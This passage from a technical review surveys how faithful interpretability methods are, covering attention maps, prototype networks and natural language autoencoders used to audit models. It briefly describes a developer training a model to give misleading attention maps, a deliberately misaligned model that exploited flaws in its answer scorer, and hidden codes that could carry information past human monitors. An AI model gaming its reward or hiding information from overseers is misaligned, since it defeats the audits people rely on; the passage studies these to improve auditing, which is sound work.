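The 2018 paper also compared these networks with LIME, which explains a model after training. LIME makes altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a linear rule to these outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues added random noise to the readable features of handwritten digits and film reviews, leaving the original images and texts clean. They then used the noisy features to fit LIME's rules and to train the contextual networks. LIME's rules matched the model almost perfectly however strong the noise was, while the contextual networks became less accurate as the noise increased. The same thing happened when they deleted some of the readable features at random.

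LIME was explaining a model that had never used the noisy features, so its close fit showed only that a flexible method can fit a rule to almost anything. A contextual explanation network must calculate its answer from the readable features, so it loses accuracy when they are bad. This is an advantage of building the explanation into the prediction, although the networks were small and the result is eight years old. The advantage also disappears if the network ignores the features, which was the concern in Uganda.

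### The dispute over attention maps

The best-known argument about attention concerns attention to the input's tokens. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers on a range of tasks and found that attention weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word.

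"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether other attention weights would give the same answer. It first shuffled a trained model's attention weights, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than a small tolerance ε. It measured the difference between weights on a scale from 0 to about 0.69, and often found very different weights with essentially the same output.

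For example, if "bankrupt" and "insolvent" both have a value of −2, the network can give them weights of 0.6 and 0.3 or of 0.3 and 0.6. Swapping the weights changes the heat map but not the output or the decision. Whether this counts against attention as an explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be the only one. *Attention is not Explanation* acknowledges that the alternatives might be equally plausible explanations if attention gives sufficient reasons rather than a complete list of them.

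Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to the search itself in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Jain and Wallace had set each attention weight freely, detached from the parameters that compute it. A trained network can't do that because it computes its weights from queries and keys. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four other tests. One replaces the learned weights with uniform ones to check whether the model needs attention for the task. Another trains a whole model to produce different weights but the same predictions.

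According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones, so Jain and Wallace had not proved that attention can't explain a decision. But by 2020 researchers had shown that a developer can train a model to give little attention to words it still relies on.

Neither side's result lets an auditor accept an attention map as it stands. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the learned weights can carry real information, but an auditor must still test separately whether they do in a particular model, especially if its developer would benefit from a misleading map.

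### Predicting what happens when words disappear

A separate test is to remove part of the model and measure the effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments that switch off one head at a time. In BERT, an early Google language model with 144 heads, most heads made little difference when removed individually, and those with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important. But if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so the test makes both look unimportant.

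Removing words from the input is a more direct test, but it is slow because the model has to run again for every removal. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry's *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead uses attention to predict the effects of removing words. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient for each head, which sets how much weight the head's attention gets. A word's score is the sum, over all heads, of each head's coefficient times its attention to the word.

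Suppose one attention head gives a weight of 0.30 to "21" and 0.10 to "the", and another gives them 0.05 and 0.60. Averaging the heads ranks "the" higher, with a score of 0.35 against 0.175 for "21". If AT2 has learned coefficients of 2 and 0 for the two heads, "21" ranks higher, with a score of 0.6 against 0.2 for "the".

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from 2,000 examples. They ran the model 32 times on each, hiding about half of the tokens at random and recording how likely the model's original response became. These 64,000 runs are needed only once. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run, whereas fitting a separate rule to each response takes at least 32 runs to reach similar quality.

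AT2 was tested by removing the five highest-scoring sources and by checking whether its scores predicted the effects of random removals. It did about as well as a much slower method on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. Simple averaging did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the model had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a match report, and averaging gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 coefficients learned from a general dataset worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

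This is the best evidence that attention weights contain usable information about what influenced a response. It also shows why a raw attention map is unreliable, since the useful heads are mixed with many others and can't be identified without doing the removals. Because the coefficients stay the same for every input, the scores are always calculated by the same rule. But the items scored are still words in a particular text. AT2 can identify "bankrupt" as important in two applications without showing that the model interpreted it the same way in both.

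### Training a model to use fewer connections

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave every link between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed:

P(gate open) = σ(q·k)

Here σ converts the match between query and key into a probability. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's prediction loss close to a target. The target was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from an original loss of 3.48, and 2.29 for the open language model OLMo-7B, up from 2.25.

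GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its links and OLMo 0.44%. On a task of copying a string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 heads in the original. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues also traced how features for "large" led to the answer "small". Five heads carried 80% of the effect in the sparse model, few enough for a person to check, compared with more than 40 in the original. But they warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. The circuits also belong to the retrained model, so an auditor can use them only if the developer deploys that version.

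### When a position no longer stands for a word

An attention map labels each position with the input word at that position. In deeper layers, the vector there also contains information from many other words, so the label may be wrong. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) traced vectors through language models and found that by the middle layers the vectors were much less similar to the original word vectors. They also shuffled the word vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the resulting maps still appeared to show linguistic relations.

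The perturbation result is a reason not to judge maps by eye, because if a map still looks sensible after shuffling, its sensible appearance before shuffling isn't good evidence. The loss of similarity is harder to interpret, because a vector can move far from its starting point and still mostly represent the same word if the layers transform all words in a similar way. Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for the attention experiments, so it is unclear how severe either problem is.

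Attention can also fail to distinguish outcomes that an auditor cares about. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that tell a model not to use a particular word. Among prompts where the pull towards the word was strong, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when the model obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. An auditor monitoring these weights would have had almost no warning of a failure, although information not reflected in the weights may have differed.

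### Attention to concepts

Attention weights might be easier to interpret if they applied to concepts instead of words. Some image classifiers do this by dividing a picture into patches, comparing the patches with a few dozen learned concept vectors, and classifying the picture from the result. The weights also show where each concept appears in the picture. If the concept vectors are the same for every picture, an auditor can directly compare the weights for two pictures of birds.

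In some of these models, though, the patches also update the concept vectors before classification, so "beak" has a different vector in each picture, as in a concept embedding model. Slot attention is even less consistent across pictures. Its unnamed slots compete for the patches, and a slot that takes the beak in one picture may take the background in the next.

A tester can check such a map by seeing whether the patch with the highest weight for "beak" is on the beak. This tests whether the model has located the concept, but the model's answer may not depend on it. To find out whether it does, the tester has to remove the concept, or replace it with a concept from another picture, and see whether the answer changes.

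Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026), in *Concept-Grounded Attention*, ran controls of this kind on a language model. They built a graph linking related concepts from the passages needed to answer 200 questions. One mechanism, Form A, increased the attention between words whose concepts were linked in the graph. With Form A on, pairs of words tied to the relevant concepts received 2.758 times as much attention as pairs tied to irrelevant ones. The ratio was 2.759 with Form A off, so Form A did not produce the difference.

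The model already attended more to the relevant words, partly because they tended to be close together. Form A's adjustments averaged 0.002, while the attention scores they modified had a standard deviation of 4.30, and no answers changed. Making the adjustments 1,000 times larger changed 122 answers but lowered the average score for overlap with the correct answers from 0.188 to 0.157.

Form B let the model attend to the concept vectors themselves. After training, it gave each relevant concept about 3.5 times as much attention as each irrelevant one. With longer training, the answer score rose from 0.188 to 0.221. Duggal and colleagues then trained and tested the same mechanism with concepts from a different question, and the score still rose to 0.213. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra trainable parameters. An auditor who saw only the attention weights and the better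 answers would probably have credited the concepts with the improvement.

A stronger method of scoring relevance widened the gap between right and wrong concepts slightly, to 0.010, but this came from only eight questions. When the researchers repeated the test on a larger model, the score was 0.281 with both the right and the wrong concepts, and 198 of the 200 answers were identical. The models had only 77 million and 250 million parameters, so a much larger one might make better use of the concepts. The researchers could not test this because they could access larger models only through an interface that did not let them add attention layers.

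## Perturbation tests and user studies of prototype explanations

Prototype networks explain a decision by showing stored training examples that the input resembles. A lender's version might explain a refusal by showing three past applicants who defaulted. Most research uses photographs, often of birds, so that anyone can compare the examples by eye. The resemblance is hard to check from the pictures, because the network computes it by comparing vectors.

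### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, the design that most later work builds on. For the 200 bird species in CUB it stores 10 prototypes each, 2,000 in all, and it classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. An image network turns the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors, one for each patch.
2. For each prototype, ProtoPNet finds the patch vector at the smallest squared distance, d².
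3. It converts that distance into a similarity score, s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the match is exact.
4. It adds up the scores for each species, using weights. Training starts with a weight of 1 for the species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, and adjusts the weights at the end.

Training also replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest training patch from the same species, so every prototype corresponds to part of a real photograph.

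In one example from the paper, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 on a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 on the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Ignoring ε, the squared distances are about 0.02 and 0.31. With only these two prototypes and the weights at their starting values, the clay-coloured sparrow would get 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 and the Brewer's sparrow 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53, which gives the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of about 98%.

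The arithmetic is transparent, but the score doesn't show what the two heads have in common. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for colour and one for shape, and the prototype was (0.6, 0.4). A patch at (0.6, 0.2) matches only its colour, and a patch at (0.4, 0.4) matches only its shape, but both are at a squared distance of 0.04 and score 3.26. In a real ProtoPNet, the vectors have at least 128 numbers, none of them labelled. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of the field's problems, includes this ambiguity between colour and shape.

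One remedy is to process colour in one branch of the network and shape and texture in another, as LucidPPN (2024) does. In a comparison in *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026), LucidPPN identified 81.5% of birds correctly, compared with 84.3% for PIP-Net, a prototype network without this separation, and 88.4% for an ordinary network. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) instead leaves ProtoPNet unchanged and explains its prototypes afterwards.

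### Looser stores

In later designs, more of the explanation depends on the input. Deformable ProtoPNet allows the parts of a prototype to shift position, which helps when a bird turns its head. The stored parts are the same in every explanation, but their arrangement varies. ProtoAttend, which Arik and Pfister developed at Google, uses attention to choose a few training examples for each input from a large pool of candidates. Two decisions can therefore share no examples, and the pool may be far too large for an auditor to review.

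*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that selects from a fixed vocabulary for each input. The model stores 1,024 part concepts, uses at most 16 for any one photograph, and assigns each location to exactly one of them. Because wheels, for example, vary in appearance, it also computes how the wheel in a photograph differs from the stored one and rounds the difference to an entry, called an attribute, in a fixed codebook for wheels. Each attribute code stands for the same vector in every photograph, whereas the input-dependent part of a MixCEM vector can take any value.

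This barely reduces accuracy on ImageNet, a large dataset of everyday images, from 83.4% for the underlying network to 83.2%. Removing the attributes lowered accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. An explanation that lists only the parts would therefore omit much of what the classifier uses. The attributes have no names, so an auditor can count them but has to look at examples to guess what each one means.

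### Changes that people can't see

If a prototype match means what it appears to mean, two pictures that look the same to a person should match the same prototypes. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that ProtoPNet can fail this test. After they added imperceptible noise to photographs of birds, a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the real head. The predicted species was still correct, so checking only the predictions would not have revealed the problem.

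In their other experiment, which needed no specially designed noise, they compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if a dataset came from two sources. When they then gave the network an uncompressed photograph of one of those species, its similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply. The network had learned to use the compression marks, but its explanation still showed two patches of bird side by side. Training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate.

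Those results come from one design, and newer ones do better. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, slightly changed each image's colours, brightness and contrast and added noise, blur and mild JPEG compression, all at once. Of the three designs tested, PIP-Net's prototypes were the most stable in where and how strongly they matched, as expected, since PIP-Net is trained to assign two altered versions of a patch to the same prototype. The order of its top prototypes still fluctuated, probably because their scores were very close.

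Schlinge and colleagues also counted how many prototypes scored at least a tenth as high as the best match. An average bird photograph had about 1,348 such prototypes out of ProtoPNet's 2,000, compared with about 68 in PIP-Net. For any given species, most of ProtoPNet's prototypes have no weight in the score, but "this looks like that" is a rather weak statement when a bird resembles two-thirds of the prototypes to some degree.

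### Whether the highlighted patch is the one that counts

ProtoPNet draws a box around the image patch that matched a prototype, but the vector it compares with the prototype also contains information from elsewhere in the image. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect by changing only pixels outside the box, choosing the changes that would weaken the match most. If the match depended only on what was inside the box, these changes would not affect it.

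In ProtoPNet, the similarity score fell by 23.7% on average and accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%. Sacha and colleagues retrained it with parts of the images masked and with a penalty for similarity maps that changed when the area outside the box was removed. After retraining, the score fell by 1.7%, and accuracy on unaltered images was no lower than before. Computing the penalty made training about 40% longer.

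Janusz and colleagues ran the same benchmark on newer models in 2026. Their own model, ProtoQuant, leaves an existing image network unchanged and matches its patches to a fixed codebook. In the table, a box movement of 0% means the box stayed where it was, and 100% means the old and new boxes don't overlap.

| Model | Fall in similarity | Box movement | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
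| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, retrained | 1.7% | 8.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| ProtoViT | 2.9% | 21.7% | 85.4% | 82.8% |
| InfoDisent | 0.1% | 0.4% | 83.7% | 67.2% |
| ProtoQuant (transformer) | 0.1% | 20.3% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| ProtoQuant (convolutional) | 6.8% | 11.7% | 87.9% | 86.2% |

InfoDisent's top prototype kept almost the same score and the same box after the perturbation, yet accuracy fell by more than 16 points. An auditor comparing the main match before and after would have seen no reason for the decisions to change. The changes must have acted through other prototypes, so a stable top prototype does not show that the model's decisions are stable.

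The transformer version of ProtoQuant has the opposite weakness. Its decisions barely changed, but its boxes moved nearly as much as ProtoPNet's. Janusz and colleagues blame current methods of drawing the boxes. They may be right, but that doesn't help a reader who has only the box to go by. The tiny fall in similarity may also make the model look more stable than it is. ProtoQuant's scores come from a sharp competition between prototypes, so a clear winner can stay close to the maximum score even if the underlying match gets worse. The models also use different image networks, which may account for some of the progress since 2023.

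Pardyl and colleagues test importance more directly by deleting one concept from DisParQ's description of a photograph and recomputing the prediction. In their examples, the four most important concepts accounted for 56–100% of the total drop in the predicted class's score. But deleting "wheel" from the description leaves the wheel in the photograph, and neighbouring patches may still carry information about it.

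### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

A network can be accurate without sensible prototypes, although high accuracy is sometimes offered as a sign that it has learned them. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the bird prototypes in ProtoViT with parts of car photographs. The best version identified 85.7% of birds correctly, compared with 87.2% with bird prototypes. The smallest version's accuracy fell more, from 84.5% to 77.8%. One explanation matched a bird's eye to a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4.

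A likely reason is that prototypes work as reference points. A surveyor can locate a point from its distances to a church, a pylon and a water tower, even though the point resembles none of them. Similarly, a network can probably identify a bird from its distances to a few thousand car parts. The result shows that accuracy can't be used as evidence that prototypes are meaningful, but it doesn't show that ordinary bird prototypes are meaningless, because Baniecki and Biecek made the swap on purpose.

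### What people can tell from the explanations

The largest test with human readers is still *HIVE* (2021), for which Kim, Meister and colleagues recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 for each of 19 studies. The studies covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree (which arranges prototypes in a decision tree) and two heat-map methods, including Grad-CAM. Kim and colleagues hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

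In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four candidate species and tried to choose the correct one, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. The last column covers only photographs the model classified correctly.

| Method | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Correct choice out of four |
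|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

Participants accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions as correct. If half of all predictions were wrong, they would have judged about 60% of them correctly, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Participants caught more errors with ProtoPNet than with the other two methods, but Grad-CAM's heat maps made it easier for them to pick the right species out of four.

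Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the patch it had matched. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was close to zero (0.06). For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship. This is weaker evidence that the ratings and scores are unrelated, since a small study can miss a real relationship.

Participants still liked having the explanations. They would give them up only for a model that was, on average, 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones. Their ratings of their own understanding fell slightly after they learned how well they had done.

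*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, hid the model's similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, although many of these models do not. The point about vague ratings is fair, but hiding the scores seems defensible because the appeal of prototypes is that people can see the resemblance for themselves. The participants were also not bird experts, who might have done better.

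The newer studies mostly use easier tasks. Pardyl and colleagues showed 120 people a prototype and had them find the matching region among four in a new picture. They succeeded 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net and 53% with a method that takes its concept names from language. Chance is 25% here too, but the 69% can't be compared with HIVE's 54.5%, because recognising a part such as a wheel is a different task from telling whether a prediction is right. In the study for *ProDG* (2026), participants chose between an explanation built from the model's strongest classes and one built from random classes, and they did worse on birds than on everyday images. A random alternative is an easy test, since the mistakes that matter usually involve classes that look alike.

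Other papers use automatic measures instead of human participants. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports prototypes that are 17% closer to the input than the best competitor's on two measures of visual similarity, but acknowledges that human judgements would be better. *OPAL* (2026) measures whether a prototype consistently falls on the same labelled body part, with and without noise. This is a useful check on stability, but it requires part labels, which only one of the paper's five fine-grained datasets has. Neither paper's measures show whether a reader would notice a wrong prediction.

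### The reader supplies the reason

With prototypes, the reader can produce a rationalisation that would usually come from the system. The network supplies two pictures and a number, and the reader works out what the pictures have in common. People do this easily even when the pairing is absurd. Baniecki and Biecek could interpret one of their car prototypes as matching black wings to black car doors, and another as matching orange to orange. They warn that such readings are only a biased guess at what the model learned, and that people make the same kind of guess with ordinary bird prototypes.

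HIVE's results are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Participants tended to believe predictions with all four methods, but no group judged predictions without an explanation, so some participants may have been inclined to accept predictions regardless of the explanation. Measuring how much the prototypes themselves persuade readers would require a study that gave some readers false matches.

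*This looks like what?* suggests using a second model, one that handles both images and text, to write out the missing reason for the similarity, for example that both patches show a bird's head with orange and blue colouring. Readers would no longer have to guess the reason themselves, but the one they were given would still be a guess. It could be tested by changing the image. If colour is the reason, changing the orange to grey should lower the similarity score.

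## Checking free-text explanations against known facts

A free-text explanation puts its reasons into words, so a checker can compare them with known facts, whereas a prototype explanation leaves the reader to work out what two pictures have in common. For a language model, the easiest facts to check are those in the text it was reading. If a description of an activation mentions a Korean king called Jungjong, anyone with the text can check whether he appears in it. A description can be accurate about the text and still be wrong about the model's reasoning, but if descriptions often get the text wrong, there is little reason to trust them about the reasoning.

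### How a natural language autoencoder works

Both halves of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation h in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it. The *reconstructor*, a copy cut off after the layer that h came from, reads only those passages and produces an estimate ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method at Anthropic, scale all activations to length 1 and report the *fraction of variance explained*:

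FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that returned h̄ whatever the text would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance from the activations is 0.5 for h̄ and 0.15 for the estimates, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Training has two stages:

1. In the *warm start*, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model must be "thinking" about where each snippet stops. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4.
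2. In *reinforcement learning*, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions, and training makes those with a lower reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the wording close to the warm-start style. The FVE rises to 0.6–0.8.

The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether a description is true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

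The researchers object that fixed dictionaries have gaps, and their audit of a deliberately misaligned model gives an example. An SAE had atoms for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea behind them, exploiting known flaws in the system that scored the model's answers. The NLA's descriptions mentioned that idea. But an NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation, which makes it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

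### Signs that the text follows the activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet about someone who grabs a carrot. The model normally ended the couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two results to the model's activation, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

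Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on arithmetic combinations of activations, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which the verbalisers had never trained on. Across four released NLAs, 80–87% of the descriptions contained the expected word ("queen" in this example), and the subtracted word almost never appeared. Association with the last word can't explain this, because the expected word still appeared 77–82% of the time when the description of the last word alone ("woman") never mentioned it.

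The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a hidden code, in which the descriptions carry information that a human reader can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. This is good evidence against a code based on exact wording or order. A code made of false claims could survive these tests, because a faithful translation keeps them.

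### How many claims the text supports

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims that NLA descriptions made about the input text and check them. Claims about themes were right most often, followed by claims about names, then details such as quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a source that wasn't in the passage. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read NLA text for its repeated themes and treat any single detail with suspicion.

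Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, put numbers on the problem for four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They used a language model from DeepSeek as three separate judges:

- The *utility* judge sees only the description and answers questions from it, such as which of ten passages really came next.
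- The *support* judge sees the description and the source text. It splits the description into claims and labels each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported, quoting the source for the first two labels.
- The *writing* judge sees only the description and counts defects such as contradictions and repetition.

Between 76.3% and 92.6% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted, yet the utility judge picked the right continuation 96.6–99.0% of the time. In one case, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the sentence was about somebody's real name, but it contained the wrong names (Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell).

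A judge may be able to choose among ten continuations from a description that only gets the theme right, so the researchers also used pairs of similar sources, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They divided the probability the judge assigned to the right answer after reading the matching description by the probability it assigned after reading the other one. This ratio was typically between about 2 and 3 after the warm start, and rose to between 3 and 11 within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. The descriptions therefore gained specific information, even though most of their claims had no support.

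A claim that is "unsupported" by the text so far could still be right about the model, for example if it describes what the model expects to come next. But invented names are errors, and an auditor who quoted a random claim from one of these NLAs would usually pick one that the source text doesn't support.

Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that confabulation rose with FVE (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90). Half of their confabulation index measures writing defects, so the correlations don't reflect false claims alone, but the share of unsupported claims also rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly flat confabulation rate on Claude models, so neither study found that better reconstruction made the text more truthful.

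### A reward for narrowing down the possibilities

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward, which depends only on the reconstructor's single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of these directions, but right and left average to zero, so the reconstructor still has no better guess. Its expected squared error stays at 2, and the verbaliser gets no reward for a true and useful description.

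The alternative, *Flow-NLA*, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, which it denoises using the text. If the true direction is right and the noisy copy falls between right and up, "horizontal" is enough to identify the direction as right. This lowers the error, so training rewards the statement. Training adds up these errors over many noise levels, from almost pure noise to almost none.

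The table shows the percentage of claims that were unsupported or contradicted. Lek and colleagues trained the last two versions themselves.

| Model | Released NLA | Standard reward | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as the standard ones and had fewer writing defects, but 61–73% of their claims still lacked support. During training, the share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its warm-start level instead of rising by up to 11 percentage points. Most of the confabulation must therefore come from the warm start, which Flow-NLA's verbaliser shares. The new reward still doesn't check claims against the source, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can favour unsupported wording.

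### Why a false description can reconstruct well

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description *identifies* an activation, not whether it correctly describes what the activation does. In their hypothetical example, the first part of a description links the activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second part describes the model as deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region. If so, removing the second part, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would have little effect on the score.

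One objection is that the score does seem to respond to truth. In Anthropic's own experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims and found that losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that these claims were all about the input text, not the model's reasoning. Deleting a false claim on a related subject also hurt reconstruction more than deleting one on an unrelated subject, as expected if the score rewards closeness to the subject.

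Another objection is that edits such as "rabbit" to "mouse" change the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words pick out a state that matters. In a similar experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number although its instructions rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often. The edit would have the same effect whether the edited state was a belief about the reward, a record of the instruction or a tendency towards certain outputs.

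Their argument shows that false claims can go unpenalized, but not how often this happens. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) gave an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B a warm start on entirely implausible statements. It reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as NLAs with a plausible start, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. NLAs were more robust to milder changes to the warm start, such as irrelevant statements or a prevailing sentiment. So the plausibility of NLA text comes largely from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking, and a high FVE doesn't show that those guesses were right.

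### Identifying an activation and telling true from false

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the argument directly on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor turned the NLA's own description and eight alternatives into vectors, which were then compared with the real activation. When the alternatives described other conversations, the vector from the NLA's own description was closer to the activation in all 320 comparisons.

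Each of the harder rivals changed a single claim. In one, the user's question was about *copyright* compliance instead of *trademark* compliance, and every other word stayed the same. Another language model wrote these rivals, and the test included only those that a judge confirmed had changed the meaning. The original now won 60.2% of the comparisons, where chance is 50%. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the true rate could be no better than guessing.

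The geometry explains the difference. The reconstruction from an original description already missed the activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, mostly neither toward nor away from the activation, so a rival description with one false claim increased the error by only 0.06 degrees. A description of another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees on average, so rewording a true description raised the error more than making one of its claims false.

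A private language between the verbaliser and reconstructor is an unlikely cause. When an outside model paraphrased a description, the reconstruction typically worsened by only 2.1% of the amount it worsened with another conversation's description, compared with 15.2% when the words were shuffled. The figure was above 25% for about 5% of the paraphrases, and reading them didn't show why.

The test assumes that the original descriptions are true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims made by the released NLA for this model were unsupported or contradicted, so some comparisons are probably between two false claims. This would push the result towards 50% even if the reconstructor could distinguish true claims from false ones. A fairer version would change only claims that someone had first checked against the conversation. The test otherwise favours the NLA, since the reconstructor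 has access to the real activation and a human monitor doesn't.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar result by changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction. This figure is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But paraphrasing had little effect on the reconstruction, while masking the content words made it much worse, which again suggests that the score depends on the general subject.

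Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose facts were all known. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false statements. A second reconstructor, trained separately, was largely unaffected by those statements but still responded to true ones. Paraphrasing and translation could miss this kind of code. So far it has appeared only in toy models, but auditors could run the same check on a full-sized NLA by training an independent reconstructor.

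### Whose knowledge the text reports

A verbaliser is a language model with its own knowledge. If an activation suggests that the text is about Japan, the verbaliser can mention the yen whether or not the other model represented it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in two methods older than NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt without any special training. LIT, an early *activation oracle*, trains a model to answer questions about activations.

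On six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency, LIT was right 64% of the time when given activations from a Llama model. An ordinary copy of that model, given the original text instead of the activations, also scored 64%. High scores on such questions therefore don't show that a method has extracted anything from the activations beyond the input text.

The researchers then trained a model on facts about invented people with invented attributes. A verbaliser without this training got none of these facts right. In the reverse test, only the verbaliser had learned the facts, so a faithful description of the other model's activations should have scored zero. LIT scored 12–45%, depending on the attribute. Some correct answers may have been guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but even those guesses came from the verbaliser's training.

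The reverse test is more convincing. In a related experiment, a simple classifier trained on the activations got only 18–38% right, so the activations may have contained little information about these people.

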